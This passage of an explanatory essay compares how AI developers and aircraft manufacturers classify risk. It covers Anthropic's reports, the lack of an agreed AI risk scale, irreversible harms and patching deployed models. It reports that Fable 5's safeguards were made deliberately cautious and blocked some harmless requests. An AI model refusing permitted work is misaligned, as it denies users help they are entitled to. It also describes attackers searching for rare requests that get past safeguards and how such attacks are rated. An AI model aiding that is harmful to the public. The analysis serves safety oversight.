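AI developers most resemble aircraft manufacturers in their position as companies. Both know much more about their products than outsiders do. Anthropic's August report measured how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed many of those measurements from the public version. Developers also face commercial deadlines. In June Anthropic explained that it had made Fable 5's safeguards deliberately cautious so it could release the model "both safely and quickly", even though this meant blocking some harmless requests.

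Manufacturers and AI developers both choose the categories that determine how much protection their products need. Boeing classified a false MCAS activation as "major". Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people make known biological or chemical weapons but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, and it acknowledged some uncertainty. In each case, a reviewer should ask what the next category up would have required the company to do.

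The comparison with aviation is much weaker for the standard itself. Investigators could show that Boeing's classification was wrong because the FAA had published a scale to check it against. AI has no agreed scale, so an outsider who thinks Anthropic's "low" rating should be "moderate" has no common definition to appeal to.

Aviation authorities used accident data to set their limit for system failures, but little such data exists for AI. Stelling and colleagues warn that AI developers may be unable to learn from accidents as older industries did, because some possible harms are global or irreversible.

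Another difference is that people, unlike birds striking an engine, deliberately search for requests that get past an AI model's safeguards. If only one request in 10 million works, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it. Anthropic therefore also judges an attack by how much it helps the attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use. It had found no attack of critical severity against Fable 5.1, but it did not expect the safeguards to be perfect.

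An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers has one advantage over an aircraft manufacturer, because it can correct a fault for every customer at once. Airlines may need until mid-2028 to install the software that keeps engine smoke out of the 737 MAX's cockpit. The developer loses this advantage if it has published the model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.
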